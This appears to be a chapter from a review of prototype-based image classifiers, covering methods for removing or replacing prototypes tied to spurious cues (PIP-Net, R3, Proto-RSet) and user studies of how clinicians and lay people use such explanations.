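Each class score is a weighted sum, so setting a prototype's weight to zero removes its effect on the score. In the earlier example with two sparrow species, the head prototype contributed 2.40 of the clay-coloured sparrow's 3.09 points. Setting that weight to zero would leave the species with 0.69 points, below the Brewer's sparrow's 0.98, so the prediction would change. The edit takes effect immediately, but it can also make correct predictions wrong.

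In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) tried this on medical images. PIP-Net suits the edit because training leaves most of its class weights at zero, leaving fewer prototypes to check. Its weights are also never negative. If it finds no relevant prototype in an image, every class score is zero and the network gives no answer.

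Their first dataset contains photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions appear next to a coloured patch, which doctors use for colour calibration, and none of the malignant ones do. The researchers pasted patches into photographs of malignant lesions to see whether the network relied on them. They then set the weights of all patch-related prototypes to zero and repeated the test:

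| Test photographs | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, unaltered | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with a patch pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Benign, with a patch | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Benign, without a patch | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| All unaltered photographs | 94.1% | 93.5% |

Before the edit, a coloured patch made the network call most malignant lesions benign. Afterwards, the patch lowered accuracy on the 361 malignant photographs by only 3.6 points, or about 13 photographs. This is the clearest evidence that removal alone can repair a network, because the researchers changed only the patch and measured its effect on the predictions. Overall accuracy barely changed, so it would not have revealed the repair.

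Nauta and colleagues used an automatic rule to choose which prototypes to remove, without anyone looking at them. They had masks that marked the coloured patches in the photographs, and they flagged every prototype whose matches overlapped a patch at least 20% of the time. They argue that people could have done this by hand, since only 119 prototypes mattered. That is plausible for prototypes whose matches always overlap a patch. But the rule also flags a prototype when only a quarter of its matches do, and a person looking at its ten best matches could easily miss it.

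The researchers found a fault by eye in a network for hip X-rays. Of the 42 prototypes that counted towards a fracture, 20 responded only to a view that the hospital takes in the emergency room when a patient can't move. Such patients often have a broken hip, so the network could do well by recognising the view. After the researchers disabled these prototypes, the network gave a score of zero to about half of the images with that view.

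The network apparently had no other evidence of a fracture in those images. Abstaining is safer than guessing, and a hospital could pass these cases to a radiologist. But these patients are especially likely to have a fracture, so the network needs more training before it is much use for them.

De Santi, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024), in *PIPNet3D*, asked doctors to choose which prototypes to remove. Their networks distinguish brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from scans of healthy people. Two radiologists rated 35 prototypes from five networks and found that about 90% showed a pattern that fitted the diagnosis. One of the others counted as evidence of health, although both radiologists saw enlarged fluid-filled spaces in it, a possible sign of Alzheimer's.

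De Santi and colleagues switched off the prototypes whose patterns did not fit. Average balanced accuracy was 82% before and after, so the doctors' edits did no measurable harm. Whether they fixed anything is unclear, because the study had no known false cue to test. De Santi and colleagues also point out that two of the rejected Alzheimer's prototypes might reflect real but unrecognised signs of the disease.

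### Replacing a bad prototype

If a species loses most of its prototypes, the network has little left to recognise it by. *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (Li, Netzorg and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents R3, a method that moves or replaces bad prototypes. R3 ends with retraining, but the paper also reports results from before that step.

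R3 starts with ratings from Mechanical Turk workers. They looked at the region a prototype had highlighted in a bird photograph and rated it from 1 (completely off the bird) to 5 (more than 80% on it). They could add or subtract a point depending on how characteristic the body part was. Six people rated each of 700 examples, and the researchers used 500 of these to train a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people will rate a highlighted region.

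The reward model learns from pairs. If it gives two regions rewards of r₁ and r₂, the probability that people prefer the first is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Rewards of 0.90 and 0.13 give a probability of about 68%. Training adjusts the rewards so that these probabilities fit the ratings. On held-out examples, the model picked the higher-rated region 90.1% of the time, although the researchers had excluded pairs with nearly equal ratings, which are the hardest.

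R3 then changes the network in three steps:

1. **Reweighing.** If a prototype has a fairly low average reward, R3 moves it to increase the sum of reward / (100 · d² + 1) over the training photographs of its class. Here d² is the squared distance from the prototype to the closest patch in a photograph. A patch with a reward of 0.9 at a squared distance of 0.01 adds 0.45 to the sum, and would add 0.9 if the prototype moved all the way to it. A patch with a reward of 0.13 could add at most 0.13, so the prototype moves towards the patches people like.
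2. **Reselection.** A prototype that matches only sky has no good patches nearby, so small moves won't help. R3 replaces it with a random patch from the same class whose average reward is high enough.
3. **Retraining.** The whole network trains again with ProtoPNet's usual loss.

The table shows accuracy on CUB for three of the networks:

| Convolutional layers | Original ProtoPNet | After steps 1 and 2 | After retraining |
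|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.6% | 50.4% | 79.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 78.7% | 58.1% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 79.8% | 62.8% | 79.5% |

Accuracy collapsed when R3 changed hundreds of the 2,000 prototypes in each network but the other layers stayed the same, because the class weights still suited the old prototypes. Editing many prototypes at once requires readjusting at least the class weights.

Retraining restored accuracy without moving the prototypes back to the background, which is a little surprising because the usual loss does not discourage background prototypes. Average activation precision, which measures how much of the highlighting lies on the bird, rose from 73.2% to 86.1% in the first two steps and was 86.8% at the end.

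R3 needed about 300 ratings to do better than no correction. A combination of six uncorrected networks scored 82.9%. After R3 with a reward model trained on only 100 ratings, the combination scored 77.7%.

The rating scale also limits what R3 can repair. It mostly measures whether a region lies on the bird, so a false cue on the bird could get a high reward. Li and colleagues note that raters judge one photograph at a time and can't see whether a prototype marks the head in one picture and the wing in another. They also worry that people might reject textures or contrasts that look odd but help identify a species. The accuracy tests used ordinary CUB photographs, so they don't show how well the corrected networks would perform if the usual backgrounds changed.

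### Letting other weights make up for a removal

Proto-RSet, from Donnelly and colleagues, keeps the convolutional layers and prototypes fixed and changes only the class weights. Its name comes from "Rashomon set", a term for all the models of one type that perform almost equally well. When a user removes a prototype, the software looks for a set of weights that doesn't use it and still performs well.

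This is feasible because, with everything else fixed, the problem has a simple shape. Let w be the list of weights and w* the list that gives the lowest loss on the training images. Near w*, the loss is approximately

loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ · (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

H is the Hessian, a table of numbers describing how steeply the loss curves upwards as the weights move away from the optimum. All the weight settings whose loss stays below a chosen limit then form an ellipsoid around w*, or an ellipse if there are only two weights.

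Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero. The points where that weight is zero form a plane (or a straight line if there are only two weights). Where the plane cuts the ellipsoid, the network performs well enough without the prototype. If the two don't meet, the software reports that the prototype can't be removed within the limit.

Suppose that a class has two prototypes, the best weights are (2, 1), and H is

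[[0.2, 0.1], [0.1, 0.2]]

Setting the first weight to zero and leaving the second at 1 changes the weights by (−2, 0). The loss rises by

½ · 0.2 · (−2)² = 0.4

If the second weight rises to 2 at the same time, the change is (−2, 1) and the loss rises by

½ · (0.2 · 4 + 2 · 0.1 · (−2) · 1 + 0.2 · 1) = 0.3

No other value of the second weight gives a lower loss. If the lowest possible loss is 1.75 and the limit is 20% above it, the loss may rise by 0.35. Zeroing the weight alone would exceed this limit, but the adjusted weights stay within it. With a limit of 10%, the loss could rise by only 0.175, so the software would not allow the removal.

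The adjustments can be large. When Donnelly and colleagues removed one prototype of the Least Auklet, another seabird in CUB, the weight of a different auklet prototype rose from 5.0 to 9.0.

Proto-RSet keeps the calculation manageable by letting each prototype count only towards its own class. A standard ProtoPNet for CUB then has 2,000 class weights instead of 400,000, and H has 4 million entries instead of 160 billion. For 18 combinations of datasets and convolutional layers, computing the ellipsoid took less than 20 minutes, and each removal took a few seconds at most.

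The researchers also removed up to 100 random prototypes from each network, and Proto-RSet maintained test accuracy throughout. A simpler method, which deletes the prototypes and refits the remaining weights from scratch, also maintained accuracy. The ellipsoid is therefore better mainly because it is faster, and also because it lets users know when a removal would hurt performance.

### Thirty-one people and a lot of coloured squares

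To test Proto-RSet with users, Donnelly and colleagues added a coloured square to every training photograph of 100 of the 200 CUB species. Each species had its own colour, and the square was a fifth as wide and a fifth as high as the photograph. They trained several ProtoPNets and chose the one with the largest gap between training and validation accuracy, a sign that it had learned to rely on the squares. (Validation images are photographs that researchers hold back to check a network.)

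This network had 1,509 prototypes. The researchers judged 27 of them clearly confounded, because the box lay entirely on a square and the three closest training patches also showed squares. They then asked people on Prolific to find and remove the prototypes that focused entirely on a square.

The researchers rejected 20 of the 51 people who finished. Those 20 had either found no more than two of the 27 prototypes or removed more than two that came from photographs without a square. The results for the other 31 therefore describe people who did the task reasonably well.

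Those 31 people removed 80.8 prototypes on average, about three times as many as the researchers had considered clearly confounded. Some of the extra removals probably made sense, since a box can lie partly on a square and partly on a bird. But others may have been careless, because the checks did not penalise people for removing a good prototype if its photograph contained a square.

People took 33.6 minutes on average to produce a corrected network. The researchers also applied each person's removals with three other methods:

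| Method | Computing time | Change in validation accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Setting weights to zero | 0.0 minutes | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Penalising the weights and refitting | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 ± 0.6 |

The numbers after ± are standard deviations across people's sets of removals.

Proto-RSet needed about one forty-fifth of the computing time of ProtoPDebug, which retrains the network to avoid forbidden patches. The whole job speeds up by less, because people spend most of the time looking at prototypes. If Proto-RSet's 33.6 minutes include the computing, the same job with ProtoPDebug would take about 125 minutes, a little under four times as long. Penalising the weights and refitting would take about 40 minutes, but the penalty only pushes a removed prototype's weight towards zero, whereas Proto-RSet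 sets it to exactly zero.

The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. The validation photographs had no squares, so a network should classify them more accurately once it has stopped relying on squares and learned to recognise the birds. In the experiment with squares on three species, ProtoPDebug raised the network's accuracy to the level of one trained on clean photographs. With Proto-RSet, accuracy stayed almost the same.

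Donnelly and colleagues present this as a success because their method preserves accuracy more reliably than ProtoPDebug. The edits did little damage, but the figure isn't evidence of a repair. The network may still have used the squares through other prototypes. Or it may have stopped using them without getting better at recognising the birds, because its convolutional layers had learned too little about them. Validation accuracy can't distinguish between these possibilities.

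ProtoPDebug's average gain of 0.8 points is well within what chance could produce. But the standard deviation was 10.4 points, so some sets of removals must have produced large gains and others large losses. The gains could be real repairs, though the paper doesn't report what distinguished them from the losses.

Zeroing the weights caused a loss of 6.4 points, although a prototype that responded only to squares would contribute little on photographs without squares. People may have removed prototypes that also helped to recognise birds. Another possible explanation is that every prototype adds a small score to its class even when it matches poorly, so a species that lost several would start at a disadvantage. Proto-RSet avoids most of this loss by raising other weights.

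A better test would be to paste the squares into the validation photographs and count how many predictions change, as in the skin-lesion experiment. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) uses this measure on small everyday images. Adding a marker changed 33.5% of the predictions of a network that had learned to rely on it, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. Further training on counterexamples reduced the first network's share to about 10%. Taking the same measurement before and after Proto-RSet would show whether the squares still influenced predictions.

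### Counting what was left

The researchers counted the remaining confounded prototypes using only one person's removals. They picked that person at random from those who had found all 27, and they counted a prototype as confounded if a square covered most of its box. Seven confounded prototypes remained after Proto-RSet and 21 after ProtoPDebug.

The underlying counts differ by a factor of three. The percentages given earlier, 0.5% and 6.3%, differ by a factor of about twelve because they are shares of different totals. They imply that the Proto-RSet network still used about 1,400 prototypes, while the ProtoPDebug network used only about 330.

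All seven were prototypes that the person had overlooked, and another round with Proto-RSet could remove them. ProtoPDebug can't guarantee removal, because training trades its penalty off against the rest of the loss. This person had found every prototype on the researchers' list and seven others remained, so even careful users may need more than one pass. The count also depends on the boxes, and the traffic-sign experiments by Gautam and colleagues showed that a prototype can respond to a square its heatmap hardly marks.

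### A refused removal

Donnelly and colleagues also used Proto-RSet themselves on a network that sorts skin lesions into seven types. Ten of its 21 prototypes either did not focus on the lesion or duplicated another prototype. The researchers removed nine, and test accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%.

Proto-RSet would not remove the tenth prototype. When the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. They conclude that the software had correctly warned them that the change was unreasonable.

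The warning about lost accuracy was correct, but the change may still have been reasonable. The prototype seemed to be confounded, and a network that relies heavily on a false cue will lose accuracy without it if the test images contain the same cue. In that case, the 57.9% could be closer to how well the network recognises lesions. The limit on the loss has the same problem because it depends on the training images. The more useful a false cue is for classifying those images, the more likely the software is to keep it. The researchers recognised this in the bird study, where they raised the limit from 10% to 20% above the lowest loss because the training data contained squares.

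To get around the refusal, they added 25 new prototypes, each the vector of a random patch from a training image, and rejected nine of them because they showed mainly background. They could then remove all ten original targets, which left 27 prototypes and the same accuracy as at the start.

This option is useful when a class has run out of good prototypes, but it does not prove that the fault is gone. The same convolutional layers produce the new vectors, so some of the 16 new prototypes that the researchers kept may respond to whatever the rejected prototype detected. The researchers judged the new prototypes by where the highlighting fell and did not test how the network responds when the cue is absent.

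### When the cue has other carriers

The mathematics of Proto-RSet shows why a removal may leave the fault in place. For two prototypes of the same class, the entry in H that links them is essentially the average over the training images of

(similarity to prototype 1) · (similarity to prototype 2) · p(1 − p)

where p is the network's probability for that class. The entry is large if both prototypes respond strongly to the same images. When a user removes one of them, the other is then a natural candidate to take over its weight.

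If the two prototypes in the worked example responded identically to every image, all four entries of H would be 0.2. Raising the second prototype's weight from 1 to 3 would fully compensate for removing the first, and the software would report no increase in loss. But if both prototypes had learned the blue square on the auklets, the network would rely on the square exactly as much as before.

Real prototypes are rarely identical, but the traffic-sign results suggest the risk is serious. After Gautam's team deleted the two suspicious prototypes, the yellow square lost most of its influence, but it regained much of that influence when they refitted the other weights on the same images. Proto-RSet also refits the remaining weights to the training images, so it could bring a fault back in the same way. In the skin-lesion experiment with PIP-Net, the researchers zeroed the weights without refitting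 them, which may be one reason the repair worked so well.

Removing the fault therefore conflicts with preserving accuracy. Zeroing the weights lowered accuracy by 6.4 points in the bird study. Readjusting them prevents most of that loss but may let the false cue influence predictions in another way. One solution would be to readjust the weights only on images that lack the cue, though someone would have to know what the cue is to collect them. Nauta and colleagues suggest refitting the last layer after removing a prototype, and cite earlier research in which a small set of images without the cue was enough to correct an ordinary network.

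A prototype may also respond to both a false cue and a real part of the bird, so removing it would discard something useful. A user could in principle split such a prototype with YoursProtoP and then remove only the half that marks the false cue. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) introduced this method and tested it on ten inconsistent prototypes of a CUB network. Splitting them raised their purity, a measure of how consistently a prototype marks one part, from 0.84 to 0.90 with no loss of accuracy.

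### What stays in the convolutional layers

These edits to the class weights don't change the vectors that the convolutional layers produce, so any information about the squares in those vectors remains. *Association Restoration Test* (2026) found something similar in ordinary networks trained to resist a false cue. Simple classifiers could still detect the cue from these networks' last features about as well as from those of networks without such training.

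This alone does not mean that the fault remains. As *Inference Dynamics* (2026) stresses, a network can represent a cue without relying on it. In the PIP-Net experiment, for example, the convolutional layers could presumably still detect a coloured patch, yet pasting one in changed few predictions. But the information is still available to the remaining prototypes and to any that a user adds.

A network can relearn a deleted prototype if it is trained further. iProto-TREX, a prototype network for text, lets users delete and swap prototypes, but Bontempelli and colleagues consider it prone to this because its loss doesn't penalise relearning a bad prototype. The same would apply to a PIP-Net or ProtoPNet that a hospital edited and later updated with new images.

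The convolutional layers may also fail to encode features that the network needs. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that training on a false cue has two separate effects. The network encodes the cue, and it gets worse at encoding the features that define the class. Neither effect was confined to a single layer. If the bird classifier had failed to learn plumage features because the squares were easier to use, no choice of class weights could supply them. This could explain the lack of improvement on photographs without squares, although nobody has tested it.

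Finally, people can remove a faulty prototype only if they notice the fault. In the Proto-RSet study, only four of the 51 participants earned the bonus for finding all the errors within 30 minutes, even though the squares were large and brightly coloured and the instructions told participants what to look for. In the networks that had learned to recognise JPEG compression, the boxes showed ordinary heads and wings, so a user would have had no reason to remove any of them.

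## Do the findings hold for experts and everyday users?

Clinicians have become clearly more accurate when given a prototype network's predictions, but there is little evidence that seeing the prototypes helped them further. Few researchers have tested this. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 486 medical imaging studies that use prototypes and analysed 101 of them in detail. Of those 101, 26 offer explanations based on image parts or past cases, and the survey found only two of these in which people tested the explanations. One had ten clinicians, and the other had a medical student and a non-expert.

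Experts might well do better than HIVE's lay participants, because they can check an explanation against what they already know.

### Estimating the age of a fetus

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) studied nine sonographers, who take ultrasound scans, and one doctor training in obstetrics. The ten clinicians estimated how far along a pregnancy was from an ultrasound image of the fetus's head. Each judged 65 images in each of three rounds, held at least a day apart. They worked without the model in the first round, saw its estimate in the second, and saw the estimate with an explanation in the third.

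The model was an adapted ProtoPNet. Because ProtoPNet is a classifier, the researchers divided weeks 13 to 42 into 13 age ranges, most about two weeks wide. They also removed small class weights to keep the display short. Four prototypes then accounted for an average of 80% of the model's reasoning, up from 42%.

| Round | Average error | Estimates within the model's range | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
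|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 23.5 days | 35% | 3.18 |
| With the prediction | 15.7 days | 70% | 3.33 |
| With the prediction and explanation | 14.3 days | 73% | 3.39 |

The predictions cut the clinicians' average error by a third. The explanations cut it by a further 1.4 days, which was not statistically significant, but they made the clinicians significantly more confident.

Nicolson and colleagues used a test that assumes different people took part in each round. Comparing each clinician's own results across rounds is more sensitive, and the paper lists the individual changes. Those changes give a 95% interval for the effect of the explanations that runs from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The explanations may have had no effect, or they may have helped more than half as much as the predictions did. They also always came last, so practice could explain some of the gain.

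The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying its estimate every time. They were experts in ultrasound but not in this task, because sonographers are not trained to estimate age by eye. They normally measure the head and look up the result on a growth chart.

Six of the ten clinicians improved when they saw explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. Some of this variation probably depended on whether the explanations led them to follow the model. One of the two who improved most went from agreeing with the model on 49% of the images to 98%. One who got worse went from 97% to 69%, and wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". But the other clinician who improved by 7.1 days still agreed with the model on only 37% of the images.

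A third clinician complained that "the heat maps and boxes often bore no relationship to the test image". The perceptual gap therefore affects clinicians as well as laypeople looking at birds.

To catch errors, people have to follow the model when it is right and resist it when it is wrong. Nicolson and colleagues counted a response as appropriate if the clinician moved towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, or did not move towards it when it wasn't. Suppose the true age is 30 weeks and a clinician's first estimate is 26. Moving to 29 is appropriate if the model's estimate is 31, but moving to 24 is inappropriate if the model's estimate is 20. Clinicians responded appropriately 65.8% of the time with predictions alone and 69.2% of the time with explanations, again not a significant difference.

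The clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to be those who improved, with a correlation of 0.74. Their ratings matched improvement more closely than people's ratings did in the earlier studies, but the clinicians gave them after the last round. Nothing the researchers measured beforehand, such as age, experience or opinion of AI, predicted who would benefit. With ten people, though, they could have detected only a very strong predictor.

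### Reading brain recordings

Clinicians gained more from a prototype network in a study that the survey leaves out because it covers only images. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, built a network that sorts EEGs, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity, into six patterns. One of the patterns is a seizure. The network compares each recording with prototypes that are themselves whole recordings, not parts of them. (Barnett also led the work on IAIA-BL, the prototype network for mammograms.)

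Eight medical professionals, including a nurse and an EEG technician, classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the network's help and once without. The researchers chose at random who had help first. Average accuracy rose from 47% without help to 71% with it, and all eight improved.

Because the order varied, practice is less likely to account for the improvement than in the ultrasound study. But the design does not separate the effect of the prototype from that of the prediction. With the network's help, people saw a bar chart of the predicted probabilities next to a similar prototype recording, and no group saw the bar chart alone. Someone who ignored the prototype and picked the tallest bar might have improved just as much. Participants also agreed with each other more often with help (62% of the time, up from 47%), as one would expect if they all followed the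 same bar chart.

According to a Duke University press release (Medical Xpress, 2024), the participants also did better than people who had used a similar "black box" algorithm in an earlier study. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanations either, because the participants were different and the new network's predictions may have been better. The new network classified recordings more accurately than the black-box network in the paper.

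None of the eight participants was an EEG expert, and the researchers had picked recordings on which experts largely agreed, so the result applies to clinicians working outside their speciality on fairly clear cases. *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (2025) presents a newer prototype model and also includes a user study. It reports that the model's reasoning fits clinical intuition, which doesn't show that the model makes clinicians more accurate.

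### Heatmaps and comparison images for chest X-rays

Radiologists benefited from explanations in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Some saw only an AI system's predictions, while others also saw heatmaps. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on X-rays with a lesion and accuracy on X-rays without one, was 79.1% without heatmaps and 83.8% with them. The 95% interval for the difference is 1.1 to 8.3 percentage points.

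Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the heatmaps must have reduced false alarms. The figures imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of the lesion-free X-rays with heatmaps and 68% without. In the earlier experiments with lay participants, adding a Grad-CAM heatmap to a confidence score made almost no difference. The results probably differ because a radiologist can recognise that a highlighted spot isn't a lesion, whereas a layperson shown a highlighted sparrow's throat still doesn't know which species it belongs to.

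Highlighted regions also did well in a direct comparison with example images. In 2022, 220 physicians in the United States diagnosed eight chest X-rays each with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. Of these physicians, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. For each physician, the advice was correct in six cases and wrong in two. One group saw boxes around the important regions. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's. Their diagnoses were correct in the following shares of cases:

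| Advice | With highlighted regions | With a comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The 7.5-point difference for correct advice was significant; the difference for wrong advice was not, but it was based on only 429 answers. Physicians with boxes spent about four seconds less on the advice and were quicker to adopt it, whether it was right or wrong. That is useful when most advice is right, but it does not help them catch errors.

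When the advice was correct, the largest gap was in a case with a broken rib, which 64% of physicians diagnosed correctly with boxes and 46% with a comparison image. A box shows where to look for a thin crack, which an X-ray of another patient's ribs doesn't do. ProtoPNet's display would show both the region and the comparison, so the experiment doesn't establish that saliency maps are better than prototypes. Three radiologists also made both kinds of explanation by hand to imitate a good system, and real heatmaps and prototypes would probably be less sensible.

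Expertise made some difference. Radiologists rated wrong advice 1.2 points less useful than correct advice on a scale from −4 to 4, while the other physicians rated it 0.4 points less useful. Radiologists seem to have been better at sensing when advice was wrong, though this does not show that they corrected more errors. When the advice was correct, boxes helped radiologists only if the system reported low confidence, and helped the other physicians only if it reported high confidence.

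Because everyone saw an explanation, the experiment can't show whether either kind is better than none. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) varied the amount of explanation in a study with 28 clinicians who work on breast cancer, and found that more explanation did not always improve diagnosis or trust.

### Experts who correct the network

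The X-ray experiment with ProtoPDebug did not involve medical experts. In *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning*, Huy, Tran and colleagues (2025) asked a doctor to inspect the prototypes in their chest X-ray network. The network ties each prototype to a named finding, such as fluid in the lung, so the doctor could check whether the patch showed that finding.

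After the review, 1,386 of the network's 1,400 prototypes remained. Removing the other 14 had a large effect on which regions the network highlighted. In X-rays with tuberculosis, the most strongly highlighted point fell inside the region marked as diseased 79.5% of the time, up from 60.9%. For an ordinary ProtoPNet, the figure was 8.8%. The F1 score fell slightly, from 94.4 to 94.0 out of 100, and Huy and colleagues suspect that the original score depended partly on false cues.

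This suggests that an expert can find faulty prototypes that laypeople would miss. A layperson can recognise a patch of sky, but can't tell when a patch of lung lacks the finding it is supposed to show. However, the researchers did not test whether the predictions still depended on a known cue by adding or removing it.

The medical student and the non-expert in the survey's count instead corrected individual predictions, but only when the probabilities of the network's top two classes differed by less than 0.3. They could draw a box around a region that the network should use or ignore. The software then multiplied the similarity scores by 1 in regions to use, by 0 in regions to ignore and by 0.2 everywhere else. The student could also reject a finding, which set its scores to zero.

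The non-expert's boxes raised F1 from 94.4 to 94.5, and the student's raised it to 94.7. Rejecting findings gave the highest F1, 95.1. With only one person of each kind, these differences are very weak evidence about the value of medical training. There was also little room for the boxes to improve F1, because even the dataset's own boxes around the disease raised it only to 94.9.

### What people say they want

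People may like an explanation that does not make them more accurate, so studies of preference do not measure whether explanations improve accuracy. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Kim also led the work on HIVE, but these participants used Merlin in everyday life, and they ranged from beginners to people who work with birds.

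The researchers had no access to Merlin's model, so they made mock-ups of four kinds of explanation: heatmaps, similar training photographs, concepts (a list of named features that count for or against a species) and prototypes. Participants saw all four for each of three real identifications. One was correct, one was a mistake that an experienced birder might make, and one was a mistake that no person would make.

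Participants preferred explanations based on concepts and prototypes, which reminded them of how people explain an identification. Some found heatmaps too coarse. One participant asked whether a heatmap or a set of similar photos would ever lead a user to take a different photo.

Seven participants said they would use explanations to decide when to trust the bird identification app. Fourteen wanted to learn to identify birds on their own, and four wanted to learn how to give the app better photographs or recordings. One preferred not to know how the app worked, saying, "No, I don't want to ruin the mystique." Before seeing any mock-ups, eight had asked for something simpler, a display of the app's confidence.

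The preference for prototypes applies to well-chosen ones, because the researchers designed the pairs of matching parts in the mock-ups. In experiments by Davoodi's team, however, people rejected more than half of the matches that real networks made. One Merlin user said they would doubt the identification if the paired parts did not look alike.

Learning from the explanations carries a risk too. Participants knew the app might use different features from those expert birders use, and they weren't very concerned. But someone who learned from the ProtoTree that separated catbirds from terns by a green leaf would learn to look for the leaf instead of a feature of the bird.

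Explanations do not have a consistent effect on clinicians' trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, a systematic review, covers seven studies of medical imaging. Explanations were associated with higher trust in four and had little or no effect in two, and the seventh was inconclusive. In the ultrasound study, average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5 when explanations were added, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clinicians' average comfort with using such a model in their own practice also fell, from 4.3 before the study to 3.5 after it.

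*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports only a very weak correlation (0.087) between clinicians' trust in a skin cancer system and how much its reasons overlapped with their own.

Users can also trust an AI too much. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings with an AI's help. They rated their trust in the AI at 8.8 on average when it explained its predictions and 7.3 when it did not. One participant, whose own results with the AI were unusually poor, commented that it had "95% correctly marked" the recordings.
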